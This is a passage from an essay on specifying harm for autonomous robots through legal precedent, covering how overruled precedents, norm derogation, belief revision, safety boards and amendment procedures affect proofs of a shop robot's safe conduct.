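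A permissive system acts unless a resulting situation is in W(B), which is roughly how most people and companies behave. If the precedents leave some situation X open, the system may act in it. A court can then rule that the conduct was wrongful without contradicting any earlier decision. That ruling puts X in W(B′), and the system is in breach if it acts the same way again. The set of histories the policy allows can only shrink, so the system's engineers have to check their certificate after every ruling that forbids something new.

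In the earlier shop example, after three decisions, a cautious robot could leave a spill unattended in 8 of the 32 situations and a permissive robot in 26. All eight involve an emergency and no child, and depend on a single decision. If a higher court overruled that decision, no situation would be settled in the shop's favour, and the next court could condemn what the cautious robot had been doing. The proof for the cautious policy fails here because it relies on B′ containing every decision in B.

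Any precedent could be overruled, because even the UK Supreme Court can depart from its own decisions. Engineers could require two separate precedents, each sufficient to settle the situation, so that overruling one would leave the other in place. That would help against an isolated reversal, but a court can overrule related precedents together, as the House of Lords did with Anns and the later cases that had relied on it.

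The cautious robot must refuse or ask for instructions in all 18 undecided situations, and with an empty case base it could do nothing. Refusing is also conduct, because a robot that stops beside a puddle to wait for an answer leaves the puddle on the floor. The cautious policy therefore works only if the robot always has at least one option that precedents already permit, such as calling an employee. An adjudicator should decide cases about these fallback options first.

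Few businesses would accept so much refusal everywhere. A reasonable compromise is to be permissive about hazards like wet floors and cautious where one mistake could kill many people.

### Removing a norm

Precedents mostly accumulate, but legislatures also repeal things. A lawmaker may want to remove a consequence that no single provision states. Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine legal philosopher, and David Makinson, an Australian logician, studied this problem in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981). They called such a removal derogation. Suppose a code contains three norms:

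1. Every spill is a hazard.
2. Staff must mark a hazard the moment it appears.
3. A shop must pay anyone hurt by a hazard that its staff should have marked and did not.

Together, the three norms make a shop pay a customer who slips on juice that a child spilled thirty seconds earlier. If the legislature finds this unfair, it can prevent it by deleting any one of them. Without the first, staff need not mark spills, although they must still mark a torn carpet. Without the second, they need not mark anything. Without the third, they must mark every hazard, but injured customers get no compensation under the code.

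Each solution removes as little as possible, since it keeps the other two norms. A legislature can use logic to find these solutions but not to choose between them, and keeping only the norms that all three share would leave an empty code. Alchourrón and Makinson therefore ranked the norms by importance. If the legislature cares most about compensation and least about the classification of spills, it should delete the first norm.

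In 1985 they and the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors turned this work into a general theory of belief revision, which concerns how to give up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. To adopt a belief that contradicts existing ones, a person first gives up enough of them to remove the conflict and then adds the new one. The standard version of the theory covers everything that a set of statements implies, as well as the statements themselves. For example, the second norm implies that staff must mark any hazard that has been there for a minute. A legislature could keep that weaker duty and drop the duty to act instantly, as a sensible drafter would. But including implied statements increases the number of possible solutions, and somebody still has to choose one.

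The robot's certificate carries over under any of the three deletions. Each one removes duties, so the set of allowed histories grows or stays the same. Customers, though, would care a great deal which norm was deleted. Deleting an exception forbids conduct that the exception had allowed, so the certificate does not automatically carry over.

### Getting undecided cases decided

A safety board, unlike a court, could answer a robot's questions before anyone was hurt, much as Prussia's law commission answered questions from judges. The board would need more than the robot's own description of the facts. It should also appoint someone to argue for the customers, who would not know that the robot had asked.

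The robots could raise more questions than a board can answer. Suppose a chain's robots apply the definition of a wet floor a million times a day, and the definition leaves 1 per cent of those situations undecided. That makes 10,000 questions a day, and a board that decides 20 cases a day could answer one in 500. Many questions would be identical once the robots had reduced them to factors, and one answer can settle several situations, so a board that began with the most common questions might quickly reduce the number it receives. But 20 factors can combine in more than a million ways, and rare combinations would keep arriving.

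Someone must also decide what happens between a new ruling and a new proof. If the board tightens the definition four times a year and each proof takes two weeks, the robots spend eight weeks a year without a current certificate. The best speed-up Elsaleh and colleagues measured, 1.92 times, would reduce this to about four weeks, but their method does not cover tightened definitions.

The operator could meanwhile stop the robots, or switch them to a restricted mode that already has a proof under the new definition, such as cleaning only when the shop is closed. The board could also wait until the proof is ready before a ruling takes effect. Waiting is reasonable for a minor tripping hazard, but not for a hazard that might soon kill someone.

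Dated versions make it easy to establish which definition a robot met on the day of an accident, but a court may apply a later one. Courts normally apply new rulings to earlier conduct, as in the Li case. The operator of a permissive robot could therefore be liable for past acts that no precedent had covered. A cautious robot's past acts would not create this liability as long as the new ruling is consistent with the old ones. A board could promise that its own decisions would apply only to future conduct, but that promise would not bind a court.

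### Codification one level up

A critic could object that these arrangements are just another code. The definition of harm can change, but engineers must still fix in advance who may change it, how a machine recognises a valid change and what it does in the meantime. Carter's worry about unforeseen cases then applies to the amendment procedure. The board might stop meeting, or the shop's owner might gain control of it, or a hazard might spread faster than the procedure can change the definition.

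The critic is right that the procedure is a kind of code. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished primary rules, which impose duties on people, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. Secondary rules include rules of change, which authorize someone to introduce or repeal primary rules, and rules of adjudication, which authorize someone to decide whether a person has broken one. Hart thought that a society with only primary rules would be static, because its rules could change only as customs slowly grew or decayed. An amendable specification fixes its secondary rules and allows its primary rules to be changed through them.

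But common-law courts also work under rules about who decides and which decisions bind. If those rules alone made a legal system a code in the sense Carter opposed, the common law he defended would be one too. Fixing the procedure instead of the definition also leaves drafters less to predict. They need to foresee how the board might fail, but not cases like sprinklers or toy cars.

This reply is good but incomplete, because judges can change their secondary rules too. From 1898 the House of Lords treated its own past decisions as binding. In 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when that seemed right, and it later used this power to overrule Anns. It was far from clear that any existing rule allowed the judges to do this, but other lawyers accepted the change. Hart wrote that "all that succeeds is success" when courts settle doubts about their own basic powers.

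A machine that accepts only amendments with the right digital signature would reject any other change, however sensible. This protects the machine from impostors but also stops well-meaning people from fixing an amendment procedure that has broken down.

If amendments are unlimited, engineers cannot prove once and for all that a system will obey whatever version of the definition is in force, because a new version could forbid every available action, including standing still. They could require every version to let the system stop safely, and then prove that it stops whenever it has no current certificate. But the board could never amend that requirement, even if stopping turned out to be dangerous, as when a robot stops in a doorway during a fire.

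### What stays fixed

The board and the courts can regulate only what the system can represent. Suppose engineers add the factor "the victim was blind", which favours the customer, doubling the number of possible situations from 32 to 64. The emergency decision still protects the shop in eight of them, but only those where the victim could see. A cautious robot that could not detect blindness may already have acted in the same situations with a blind victim, treating them as settled. Adding a factor can therefore expose the robot to liability even if no court overrules a decision.

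The world model can also become outdated without any change in the law. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once people are used to automated vehicles, they might drive more aggressively around them, which could invalidate an earlier safety assessment.

Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes repairing such an assumption in the proof of a verified program that frees unused computer memory. The proof assumed that older pieces of data never point to newer ones, which was true while programs could not alter data after creating it. When developers allowed alterations, the assumption became false. Keeping it would have made the proof easier, but the proof would have excluded the programs that the new version was for. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed a weaker assumption, that the program records every pointer from older data to newer data, and Wang judged it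 right. After the main theorem had passed, an audit found the old assumption still in part of the specification.

The choice of adjudicator may be the hardest to revise. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, partly links the adaptability of common-law rules to legitimacy. The common law lacks a statute's democratic backing, so it must keep public acceptance in other ways, and judges can qualify or distinguish its rules in later cases. A safety board would lack that backing too, and a company that appointed its own board would have trouble persuading injured customers to accept its rulings. Engineers can add a procedure for replacing the board, but whoever controls that procedure has the final say over what counts as harm.
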